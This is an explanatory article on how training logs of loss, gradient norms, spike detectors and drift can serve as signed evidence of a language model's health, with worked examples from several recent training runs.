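# Signed training-time measurements of loss, gradients, entropy and drift as evidence of a model's health

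## What is measured during training, and what makes a measurement evidence

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections. The training software logs the size of the prediction error, the size of each correction, and how far the model has moved from an earlier version. Engineers read these logs to catch runs that are going wrong. A more recent idea is to sign the logged measurements cryptographically and give them to outsiders as evidence that a model is healthy.

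Outsiders such as regulators, insurers or customers see only what a developer chooses to report. Fields (2026), who proposes signed health certificates for large models in *The Model State Attestation Framework*, objects that training logs are self-reported and that nobody can verify them. Repeating the training as a check is rarely possible either, because even a faithful rerun of a published recipe ends at slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that this happens because computers round after every addition and different hardware adds in different orders.

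### One training step

OPEN-1B, a small language model with 1.61 billion weights, is a convenient example because the company Gensyn published the whole recipe for it. Like other language models, it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

A step begins with a batch of text. For most of the run this was 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in all, spread over 48 graphics processors (GPUs). In the forward pass, the network runs over the batch with its current weights and gives, at each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss compares those probabilities with the text:

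L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

where the sum runs over the N positions that count. A model that spread its guesses evenly over OPEN-1B's 128,256 possible tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. The real model averaged 2.60 over its last 2,000 steps, which is what a model would get by giving the correct token a probability of about 7% every time.

In the backward pass, the software computes for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight changed a little. These derivatives together form the gradient g, and its length is the gradient norm:

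‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

Occasionally a batch produces a very large gradient. Clipping limits the damage by multiplying the whole gradient by c/‖g‖ whenever its norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c. OPEN-1B used the common limit of 1.0, so a gradient of norm 4 was reduced to a quarter of its size before the next stage. Gensyn's engineers logged the norm before clipping. A norm logged afterward could never exceed 1.0, so it would not show how far a gradient had exceeded the limit.

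Last comes the weight update. OPEN-1B used an optimiser called AdamW, which keeps two moving averages for each weight (running averages in which older values count for less). One, m, follows the gradient and the other, v, follows its square. Slightly simplified, the rule is

new w = w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λw )

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, λ pulls the weight slightly towards zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training OPEN-1B repeated this cycle 80,957 times, at about 28 seconds a step for most of the run.

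| Signal | Where the software reads it |
|---|---|
| Loss | End of the forward pass |
| Output entropy: how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | Same place, from the same probabilities |
| Attention entropy: how evenly an attention head (a part that draws on earlier tokens) spreads its weight over them | Inside the forward pass, layer by layer |
| Gradient norm | After the backward pass, before clipping |
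| Size of the weights and of their changes | After the update |
| Drift score: distance from a fixed reference | Between steps, against a saved reference |
| Validation loss and benchmark scores | Outside the cycle, on text or tasks kept out of training |

Training already computes the loss and, if it uses gradient clipping, the gradient norm, so logging them at every step adds almost no overhead. Other quantities are measured less often. Gensyn logged the size of OPEN-1B's weights every 100 steps, and *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports validation loss every 1,000 steps. Much of the slower analysis uses checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state.

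### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers run this cycle in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage left. Pretraining is the longest stage and gives the model most of its knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, was trained to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then continued the same task in a shorter "mid-training" stage, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data with longer documents.

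Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction task but changes the text to demonstrations of what the developers want, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no demonstrations. The model produces its own text or acts in an environment (such as a search engine or a simulated user), a program scores the outcome, and the update makes the successful behaviour more probable. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its model SmolLM3, almost every effective recipe after pretraining starts with fine-tuning. But the K2 Team ran RL first on its largest model and fine-tuned afterwards.

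The same number in the log can mean different things in different stages of training. In RL the loss no longer measures prediction error on a fixed body of text, so its level is hard to interpret. Even within pretraining, the loss can jump when nothing is wrong. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of one phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the next, after the team had switched to a new mixture of data and restarted the optimiser.

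Some changes to the weights also happen outside the cycle. The K2 Team averaged several checkpoints into one between pretraining and mid-training, and later merged five separately trained RL models into one in a few minutes. Neither operation is a training step, so a step-by-step log has no entry for it.

### Four meanings of "health"

People call a model or a training run healthy for at least four reasons, and the reasons can come apart.

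Optimisation is stable when the updates keep lowering the loss without growing uncontrollably. Failures usually show up in the training log. The loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 late in its first phase, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Developers now routinely check a few signals for this kind of problem. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same family, lists loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss), gradient norms and the size of the weights.

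A separate condition is that the hardware computes correctly. A defective chip can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) followed pretraining on faulty machines and found that the loss stayed similar while the weights drifted from the correct ones. The size of the first disturbance also does not reliably predict the harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

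Benchmarks test whether the model can do what its training should have taught it, and whether it has kept the abilities that earlier checkpoints had.

Health also includes intended behaviour, meaning that the model acts as its developers meant it to. Even a capable model can fail to do this. When Hugging Face fine-tuned SmolLM3, the benchmark scores looked acceptable, but the model ignored everything in the system message, the text that sets its role in a conversation. A bug in the data processing had removed all system messages from the training set. Deliberate tampering can also cause this kind of failure. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger.

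SmolLM3's pretraining was a clear case of a run that was stable but faulty. The 3-billion-weight model trained for two days with nothing suspicious in the logs. At around one trillion tokens, the team compared its benchmark scores with those of its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same point in training. SmolLM3's scores were rising, but too slowly, and they were lower than SmolLM2's despite its larger size and better data.

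Optimisation was stable throughout Hugging Face's training run, but the model's abilities fell short because of an error in a line of code. The team had split the model across pairs of GPUs, and both halves drew their starting weights from the same random seed, which left the halves correlated. The team fixed the seed and restarted the run from the beginning.

The bug did affect the loss. When the team trained a smaller model with and without the split, the split version had a consistently higher loss. But the original curve looked fine on its own, and seeing the effect required a second run for comparison.

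### The likelihood ratio

SmolLM3's loss would have fallen smoothly with the bug or without it, so the smooth fall was hardly evidence about the bug at all. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For an observation E and a fault F, it is

LR = P(E | F) / P(E | no F)

or in words, the probability of the observation in faulty runs divided by its probability in sound ones. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

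Suppose that one run in twenty has a certain fault (odds of 1 to 19), and that an alarm goes off in 80% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones:

- Alarm: LR = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. The odds become 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.
- No alarm: LR = 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22. The odds become about 1 to 85, a probability of about 1.2%.

A health certificate relies on the second line, the case where no alarm went off. The absence of an alarm is evidence of health only if the fault in question would usually have set one off. If the fault doesn't affect the signal, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, and a log with no alarms leaves the odds unchanged at 1 to 19. Anyone judging the strength of the evidence must therefore first name the fault and the sense of health it damages.

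Real figures for both probabilities are scarce, but even one of them can set a bound. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training software. Over three software frameworks and five models it found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent: the run carried on and the loss fell. At least 16 of those 32 sat in runs that had passed a check for stable training from start to finish. So on this count at least half of the silent problems get through, and even if every sound run passed too, a pass would have a likelihood ratio no lower than 0.5. It could at most halve the odds of a silent problem. (The 61 are the problems that one team found in a few models, many of them newly released, so the fraction may well differ elsewhere.)

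A clipped step is little evidence of a fault when healthy runs clip at almost every step. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual models, reports 32 runs that all finished without an invalid loss or gradient value. After the opening warmup, the gradient norm in these runs exceeded 1 on at least 98.7% of steps. No fault could raise that share above 100%, so in runs like these the likelihood ratio of "the norm exceeded 1 on this step" is at most 1/0.987, or about 1.01. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, likewise describes its runs as extremely stable although clipping applied at almost every step.

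In OPEN-1B, the norm passed the same limit on only 0.16% of steps once training had settled. Donaghy and colleagues think unusual batches explain those steps better than instability does. A rate that low allows a ratio of up to 625, but the actual ratio is unknown because nobody has measured how often a comparable faulty run would pass the limit.

A ratio also depends on the rule used to read the number, and the same log can be read with a weak rule or a strong one. One of the problems in *Plumbline* came from code that scrambled part of the model gpt-oss-20b while loading it. Training then started at a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives. The loss then fell, and the run passed because the check tested only whether training was stable. A rule that compared the starting loss with the expected value would have caught the error at the first step.

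Several alarms can be no stronger as evidence than one. If two signals are independent, both among faulty runs and among sound ones, their likelihood ratios multiply, but often the signals are not independent. The gradient norm of *Manacá-1B* stayed near 0.10 for most of training but jumped a few times, once to 24.5, and each jump coincided with a brief loss spike. The developers regard the run as healthy. Counting a jump and its loss spike as two separate pieces of evidence would count one event twice.

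The formula also shows what signing could add. Without a signature, an outsider sees only that the developer reports a clean log, and a developer who knows of a fault may report one anyway. If all developers reported clean logs whether or not there was a fault, the likelihood ratio would be 1. A trustworthy signature can at best restore the likelihood ratio of the log itself.

An accurate training log can still omit much of what happened. In the first pretraining phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, 83 loss spikes occurred on the path that led to the final weights, and another 184 occurred on stretches of training that the team discarded when it went back to a checkpoint. The K2 Team published both counts, but a log of the final path alone would have shown fewer than a third of the spikes.

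## Training loss and loss spikes

At each position in a text, a language model produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The loss at one position, −log p(correct token), is also called the cross-entropy and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, 4.6 nats at 1%, and 6.9 nats at 0.1%. The software logs the mean loss over the batch.

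Developers can change the mean training loss without improving the model. Many add a penalty called z-loss, which discourages large logits, and the logged loss may or may not include it. They also decide which tokens count. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model that uses 11 billion of its weights for each token, notes when the engineers began to leave "meta tokens" out of the loss. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) left out high-loss tokens, as little as 0.2% of the total. The visible spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well. So a loss curve is hard to interpret without the exact formula used to compute it.

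### The shape of a normal curve

The loss starts near the logarithm of the vocabulary size and falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly. Its behavior late in training depends largely on the learning rate. A cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak to a low value along half a cosine wave, and the loss usually keeps falling as the updates shrink and the weights settle. With a constant rate, the weights keep fluctuating, so the loss doesn't fall as far as it could until the developers lower the rate.

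For *K2-V2*, the K2 Team compared learning-rate schedules on a model with 257 million parameters. The held-out loss was 2.815 with cosine decay to zero, 2.817 with linear decay to zero, and 2.845 with cosine decay to 10% of the peak rate, so the final rate mattered more than the shape of the decay.

The K2-Horizon team kept five of its six models at the peak learning rate until the end of pretraining. It then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, and lowered the rate itself during the first stage of mid-training. The largest model's loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 over that stage, though some of the drop probably came from learning the new data.

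A flat loss curve can also come from the learning rate schedule. Late in the K2-V2 run, the loss and the size of the weights almost stopped changing once the learning rate dropped below 1% of its peak. The team suspected a limit of numerical precision and held the learning rate at 1% of its peak from then on.

### Training loss, held-out loss and loss by domain

The software computes the training loss on each batch before the update, so on fresh text it is nearly a fair test of the model. But the loss also depends on the mix of data in the batches, which changes during training. Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66, while its held-out loss, measured on text kept out of training, fell from 2.65 to 2.61. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the rise to the changing mix of data. Someone who saw only the training curve would have thought the model was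 getting worse.

A change in the data mixture can raise the loss even if the model predicts each kind of text as well as before. Suppose a model's loss is 0.8 nats per token on code and 2.4 on web text. A batch with equal parts of each has a loss of 1.60. If the share of code drops to 40%, the loss rises to 1.76. This effect probably contributed to the jump in loss between the two phases of the largest K2-Horizon model, because the new mixture contained more web text and less source code. Measuring the loss separately for each domain removes the effect.

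Held-out loss also helps show whether a fall in training loss comes from memorisation. Training loss can fall on repeated text simply because the model has seen it before. The K2-V2 team repeated documents that were common on the web, some with a weight of 10.

Loss per token is comparable only between models that use the same vocabulary. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others have about 251,000, so the smallest model splits the same text into more tokens and its loss is averaged over shorter pieces of text.

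### Detecting a spike

A spike is a departure from the recent level of the loss, so a detector needs an estimate of that level and of the normal noise around it. The one in *K2-V2* uses medians for both. For the loss yₜ at step t it computes

mₜ = median of the losses in the window

MADₜ = median of |yₛ − mₛ| over the steps s in the window

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

and flags the step if zₜ is above 5. The window covers the most recent 1% of the run's total length, or about 12,500 steps for K2-V2. Each earlier loss is compared with the median at its own step, so that the slow decline of the curve does not count as noise. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve.

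If the median loss is 2.100 and the MAD is 0.004, a new loss of 2.140 is 0.040 above the median. The scaled deviation is 1.4826 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0059, so z is about 6.7, which is above the threshold of 5, and the step counts as a spike. Normally distributed noise would exceed that threshold only about once in 3.5 million steps. Real batches are less regular, so some flagged steps will come from unusual batches and not be a sign of trouble.

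*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the open OLMo 2 models, instead defines a spike score as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations away from the average of the last 1,000. With the same noise, the loss of 2.140 would not count as a spike. The two scores differ more after a big spike. If one loss among the last 1,000 was one nat too high, the standard deviation rises from about 0.006 to 0.032, and a second spike must be about 0.22 high to count. The first spike would barely affect the median-based score, which would be more than 30 for a second spike of that height.

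Other papers define spikes differently. *MXNorm* (2026), which studies a cheaper way of rescaling a network's internal values, sums the area of the loss curve that lies more than three standard deviations above an eight-step running minimum. A loss that jumps and stays high soon stops adding to this score, because the running minimum rises to match it. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) measures spike height, frequency and average duration separately. Spike counts from different reports are therefore comparable only if the detectors match.

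### Spikes and restarts in K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

The K2 Team used the z-score to analyse its runs afterwards. During training, it used a cruder monitor that could restart a run automatically. The monitor was meant to ignore narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, and react to wide ones, which the team had seen harm performance on later tasks (K2-V2).

On the largest K2-Horizon model, the monitor read the recent losses every 30 minutes. It called for a restart if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and rose above 1.2 at least once during them. Training then resumed from the last checkpoint before the spike. The software saved checkpoints about every 250 steps. Because the limits are fixed loss values, they need resetting whenever the normal loss changes. In the second phase, the loss still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps, so it would have been above the lower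 limit most of the time even in healthy training.

The z-score detected much smaller events. In one case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step (a z of about 15) and training continued unaffected. In another, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team rewound about 2,500 steps and repeated the same stretch without a spike.

The K2 Team reports that the vast majority of K2-V2's spikes fell in the first 40% of training, especially the first 20%, but does not give a total. *K2-Horizon* gives full counts. In the table, an episode lasts from the first step with z above 5 until z has stayed below 2 for three steps. A rollback is a jump back of more than 250 steps.

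| Run | Steps | Episodes on the final path | Episodes on discarded stretches | Share of all episodes in the first 40% | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
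| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The number of loss spikes is a poor guide to how troubled a run was. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on its final path but needed one rollback, and the K2 Team counts it among the stable runs. The 375B model had 83 on the final path of its first phase but needed 29 rollbacks. The deepest of these discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

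Resuming from an earlier checkpoint did not always help. When the loss of the 375B model jumped to about 18 near step 199,555, training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The spikes stopped recurring there only after training returned to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later, and training resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before a rollback to a slightly earlier checkpoint got past them. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can repeat a rollback, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint.

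The record has to include the discarded stretches of training. If a team goes back to an earlier checkpoint after every spike and retries until it gets through, its final path will contain no spikes, however unstable the training was. A clean final path then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way about stability. The K2 Team kept the discarded stretches in its analysis of both model families, and scored them against the median and deviation of the final path so that one standard applied throughout. A log also has to identify each attempt and the checkpoint it started from, because a log indexed by step number alone can hold only one version of a given step, such as step 199,538.

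### What causes spikes

One possible cause of loss spikes, which the K2 Team repeats from earlier research, is a lag in the optimiser. AdamW divides the average gradient m by √v, where v is the average squared gradient. If gradients suddenly grow and v is slow to follow, AdamW divides by too small a number and moves the weights too far. Suppose that a weight's gradient has long been 0.01 and then stays at 0.1. If m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%, a common default, the tenth step at 0.1 moves the weight by almost five times the learning rate. If v keeps only 95%, as in K2-Horizon, that step is about 1.1 times the learning rate. The lag may well explain spikes in other runs, but it should be mild with K2-Horizon's settings.

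There is more direct evidence that data causes spikes. The OLMo team found many long repetitive sequences in the batches where its earlier model had spiked. Removing documents in which a short string of tokens repeated 32 times or more, and masking any that remained, eliminated many of the gradient spikes. But a sequence that caused a spike in a large model did not always cause one in a small model, and changing the order of the data could also determine whether a spike occurred.

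Loss spikes depend on the state of the model as well as the batch. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, they only postponed the next spike. The replays near step 199,538 are consistent with this, if they used the same batches each time. The spike kept returning when training restarted from one checkpoint, but not when the model reached that point by a different route. The starting weights also matter. In a test that the OLMo team had deliberately made unstable, a different initialisation method removed the loss spikes.

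A high learning rate makes spikes more likely, and the K2 Team suspects that it also affects when they happen. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate followed a cosine schedule, had 91% of its episodes in the first 40% of training. In the constant-rate runs, the share was 43% to 67%, closer to the 40% that an even spread would give. K2-V2 also used a cosine schedule and had its spikes early. These results fit the team's explanation, but the 0.9B model also differed from the constant-rate runs in size, vocabulary and length of training, which may account for some of the difference.

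Chen and colleagues studied a slower failure that they call a time-bomb spike. They trained a model with 404 million weights at seven learning rates. Two runs had nearly identical loss curves for most of training, but then the loss in the run with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered.

They traced the failure to rounding in the last layer, where AdamW lets the average logit drift. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only whole numbers. After an upward drift of 200, logits of 2.1 and 1.8 both round to 202, so their tokens get the same probability.

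The experiments support this account. In models with 28 million weights, the logits grew at every level of precision. The run with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, a mixed-precision run failed later, and a run with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable. Changing the optimiser for that layer alone also prevented the failure. The models were small, and the researchers trained them at high learning rates to provoke spikes, so how often large runs fail this way is an open question. Still, a smooth loss over the first half of a run is weak evidence that the second half will be smooth too.

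Large runs can apparently avoid spikes almost entirely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike". Its developers used an optimiser called Muon and added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever an attention score (which governs how strongly one token draws on another) exceeds 100. In a smaller model trained without the rule, these scores quickly passed 1,000. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a single spike over its whole run.

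The Kimi K2 training run is also some evidence against the claim that a constant learning rate is enough to cause late spikes. According to *kimi K2*, a third-party summary of the report, the rate stayed constant for the first 10 trillion tokens.

Kimi's zero spikes and K2-Horizon's 83 are not directly comparable, though, because one comes from inspecting a plot by eye and the other from a formula. Kimi's developers saw no spikes in an unsmoothed plot of the loss at every step, excluding the very beginning. The K2-Horizon formula also catches jumps lasting a single step, and half of the episodes in the 375B model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. Jumps of a few hundredths of a nat are hard to see on a curve with hundreds of thousands of points. A plot of the final path also would not show any stretch that the developers had discarded.

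### What an average hides

Even a perfect spike detector can find only damage that noticeably raises the mean loss. If the loss on 0.1% of the tokens rises by 3 nats, the model gives each of those tokens about a twentieth of its former probability, but the mean rises by only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 nats. With the noise of the worked example, the z-score is only about 0.5. About 1% of all tokens would have to become that much worse before the detector flagged a spike. If the damage came on gradually, the median would rise with the loss, and the detector might never flag any step.

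Patents made up about 0.11% of the K2-V2 training data, so if a model became 3 nats worse on every patent, its overall loss would barely rise. A separate loss for patents would rise by the full 3 nats. Each batch contained about 11,000 patent tokens on average, which is plenty for measuring a change of that size.

*K2-Horizon* reports a temporary drop in benchmark scores without a loss spike. When the team tested the 3.7B model 20,000 steps into mid-training, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by about 28 percentage points. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen by about 15. Both scores had recovered by the next test. The cause is unclear, and the model may not have lost any ability. On K2-V2, the same team blamed unstable GSM8K scores partly on changes in how the model formatted its answers, which the scoring program then failed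 to read.

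## Gradient norms

The loss measures the model's error on a batch, while the gradient norm measures how steeply that error changes with the weights. One can jump while the other barely changes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *SPAM* that loss bumps small enough to overlook came with gradients up to 1,000 times larger than typical.

### Global and per-layer norms

Training software stores a model's weights in separate arrays, several for each layer, and can compute a gradient norm for each array. The number that usually appears in a log is the global L2 norm, which combines them:

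‖g‖ = √(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖g_K‖²)

where K is the number of arrays. The result is the same as squaring and adding the derivatives of all the weights at once.

The global norm is computed from the squares of the arrays' norms, so the arrays with the largest gradients dominate it. If the global norm is 0.50 and the norm of one small array rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, the global norm rises only to 0.51, which is well within ordinary noise. Detecting trouble in a single layer therefore requires the per-layer norms.

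Spikes are also spread very unevenly across the layers. Huang and colleagues counted them for each weight over the first 1,000 steps of training a model with about 60 million weights, calling a gradient value a spike if it was more than 50 times its average size. The normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, have only 8,704 weights but had 949,302 spikes, or about 109 per weight. The attention layers had about 0.01 per weight. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had the most spikes in total, about 12 million. Many of those may be harmless, because a rare token's vector gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the batch, so its average gradient is tiny and an ordinary gradient can count as a spike.

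### Logging before or after clipping

Norms logged after clipping can't show how large a spike was. The largest norm in *CAST* (2026), a comparison of clipping methods, was 918.79. In a log taken after clipping at 1.0, both that norm and a norm of 1.01 would appear as 1.0. So a log should contain norms measured before clipping, labelled as such, and the clipping limit at each step if it changes during training.

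Clipping shrank the gradient before the update, so a norm above the limit doesn't mean the weights moved too far. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) treats isolated spikes as possible signs of an unusually difficult batch. It would count only persistent growth, repeated extreme values, invalid numbers, or a simultaneous rise in validation loss as evidence of instability.

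A fixed limit also detects spikes poorly, because the normal size of the gradient changes during training. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 1.0. Early in training, when the average norm is about 0.8, the limit clips a gradient with norm 1.2, which is only 1.5 times the average. After the average has fallen to 0.2, a gradient with norm 0.9 passes unclipped even though it is 4.5 times the average.

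### The ratio test and its trap

A simple alarm avoids the fixed limit by dividing the current norm by its moving average, and goes off if the ratio exceeds 10. The average follows the rule

aₜ = b · aₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) · ‖gₜ‖

where the decay b is the share of the old average that remains after each step. The test works if the software divides ‖gₜ‖ by aₜ₋₁, the average of the earlier steps. But if it updates the average first and divides by aₜ, a large norm also raises the number it is compared with.

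Let x = ‖gₜ‖ / aₜ₋₁ be the true size of the jump. Dividing by the updated average gives

ratio = x / (b + (1 − b)x)

Since b is positive, the denominator is larger than (1 − b)x, so the ratio is smaller than 1/(1 − b), however large the jump. With b = 0.9 the bound is 10, and the alarm can never go off. Even a norm 1,000 times the average gives a ratio of only 9.9.

| Decay b | Upper bound on the ratio | Jump needed for an alarm above 10 |
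|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | No jump is large enough |
| 0.95 | 20 | More than 19 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | More than 11 times |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | More than 10.1 times |

A monitor with this mistake and b = 0.9 would never raise an alarm, whether the run was sound or faulty. The absence of alarms would therefore have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, even if the log were signed.

The order of comparing and updating matters in published methods too. Huang and colleagues' optimiser compares the square of each weight's gradient with v, the moving average of past squares, and shrinks the gradient if the square is more than 5,000 times v. Their pseudocode makes this comparison before updating v. If v already included the current gradient, its decay of 0.999 would limit the ratio to 1,000, and the optimiser would never shrink a gradient.

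Kumar and colleagues' method, ZClip, clips a gradient when its norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the moving average. The equations in their paper include the current norm in both the average and the standard deviation, while the pseudocode uses only past values. Under the equations, a norm could never score more than 1/√(1 − b) standard deviations above the average, where b is the decay. For their decay of 0.97, that limit is about 5.8. A norm could still trigger clipping, but it would have to be 2.8 standard deviations above the average, with both computed from past values. With a decay of 0.95 and a threshold of 5, no norm would trigger clipping.

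An average that uses only past values still includes a spike one step later. Suppose the average is 0.1, b is 0.9, and two gradients of norm 5 arrive in a row. The first has a ratio of 50 and sets off the alarm. It also raises the average to 0.59, so the second has a ratio of only 8.5 and passes. Kumar and colleagues reduce this effect by adding the clipped norm to the average instead of the original one. They advise against leaving spikes out entirely, since the average would then be too low and the clipping too aggressive. Their method takes the average's starting value from the first 25 steps.

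*CAST* counts a relative spike at each step where the gradient norm is more than twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. A single spike barely moves this median. Between steps 501 and 5,000, the run with the paper's own method had one relative spike, a run with ZClip had 75, and another run had 422. These figures count steps rather than separate events. If the norm tripled and stayed there, that one change would add about 50 to the count, because the median would take about 50 steps to rise to the new level.

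### Harmless causes of change

A larger batch usually lowers the norm. The gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, so it contains the average gradient G over all the data plus noise that shrinks as the batch grows. If the examples are independent, the expected squared norm is

‖G‖² + S/B

where S measures how much single examples differ and B is the number of examples in the batch. When the noise dominates, making the batch four times as large halves the norm. A developer who enlarges the batch partway through training would see the norm drop suddenly with nothing wrong.

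New data can also change the norm. Huang and colleagues saw fewer gradient spikes on a cleaner dataset, though some remained. Slow drift is also common in runs that end well. In *K2-V2*, the norm drifted upward until about halfway through training, then fell but stayed above its starting level.

Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule can together make the gradient norm rise late in a healthy run. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. The explanation starts with layers whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer. Doubling all the weights of such a layer doesn't change the network's output, because the normalisation cancels the doubling. The loss therefore doesn't change when the weights move along their own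 direction, so the gradient is at right angles to them.

By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles always makes the weight vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, the new length is

‖new w‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖w‖² + η² ‖g‖²

The length stops changing when the two effects balance. Leaving out a tiny term in (ηλ)², this happens when

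‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

The learning rate η is in the denominator, so the ratio rises as the schedule lowers η. Cutting η to a quarter doubles the ratio. The weights shrink, and in a layer of this kind halving the weights doubles the gradient, so the gradient norm itself rises. Near the end, the steps become too small for the weights to shrink as fast as the formula assumes, so the ratio is lower than the formula predicts.

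Defazio checked the formula on an image classifier trained with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The formula predicts a ratio of about 0.045 for these settings, and the layers soon converged on it after starting with different ratios. For AdamW the derivation gives the same expression, but it needs rougher assumptions and measures the two lengths differently. The theory applies only approximately to language models, because they don't follow the simple pattern of one layer feeding directly into normalisation.

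An experiment supports the explanation anyway. Defazio changed AdamW so that weight decay falls in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. This largely removed the late rise in the language model's gradient norm and lowered its loss. The rise may therefore be a sign that a run could have gone better, but it doesn't mean that the run has broken down. In the image classifier, the same correction removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slower one throughout training, which the theory doesn't explain.

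*ScheduleFree+* (2026) also found that weight decay affects the gradient norm in a training method that needs no learning-rate schedule. The norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002.

A ratio test would not flag a doubling of the gradient norm spread over thousands of steps, but a fixed limit based on the middle of the run might raise a false alarm. Short trial runs are a poor guide to such a limit, since Defazio reports that 10 billion tokens were too few for the late rise to appear.

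### Does the norm warn of loss spikes?

The best direct test of whether gradient norms predict loss spikes comes from the 375B model in *K2-Horizon*, which had many spikes to study. The K2 Team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step as a function of the log gradient norm in the preceding steps. They controlled for the time since the last spike, the time since the last restart, and the number of recent spikes.

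The controls are needed because spikes cluster. Shortly after one spike, the norm may still be high and another spike may be more likely. Without the controls, the norm could seem to predict the next spike when both were effects of the previous one. Restarts matter for a similar reason, because spikes on this model often recurred soon after training resumed from a checkpoint.

Only the last ten steps before a spike contained a clear signal. For each standard deviation that the log norm was elevated over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times higher in the first phase of pretraining and 1.8 times higher in the second. Elevations 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable effect. The team doesn't treat even the later elevation as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

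Spikes are also too rare for an odds ratio of 1.9 to make one likely. The first phase had 267 spike episodes in more than 210,000 steps, including the discarded stretches, so fewer than 0.13% of steps began one. When the norm is two standard deviations above normal, the odds are about 3.6 times higher, but the chance of a spike at the next step is still under 0.5%. An engineer who stopped training at every such elevation would nearly always do so unnecessarily. The team's automatic monitor, which checked the loss every 30 minutes, would usually have been too slow to act on a warning of ten steps.

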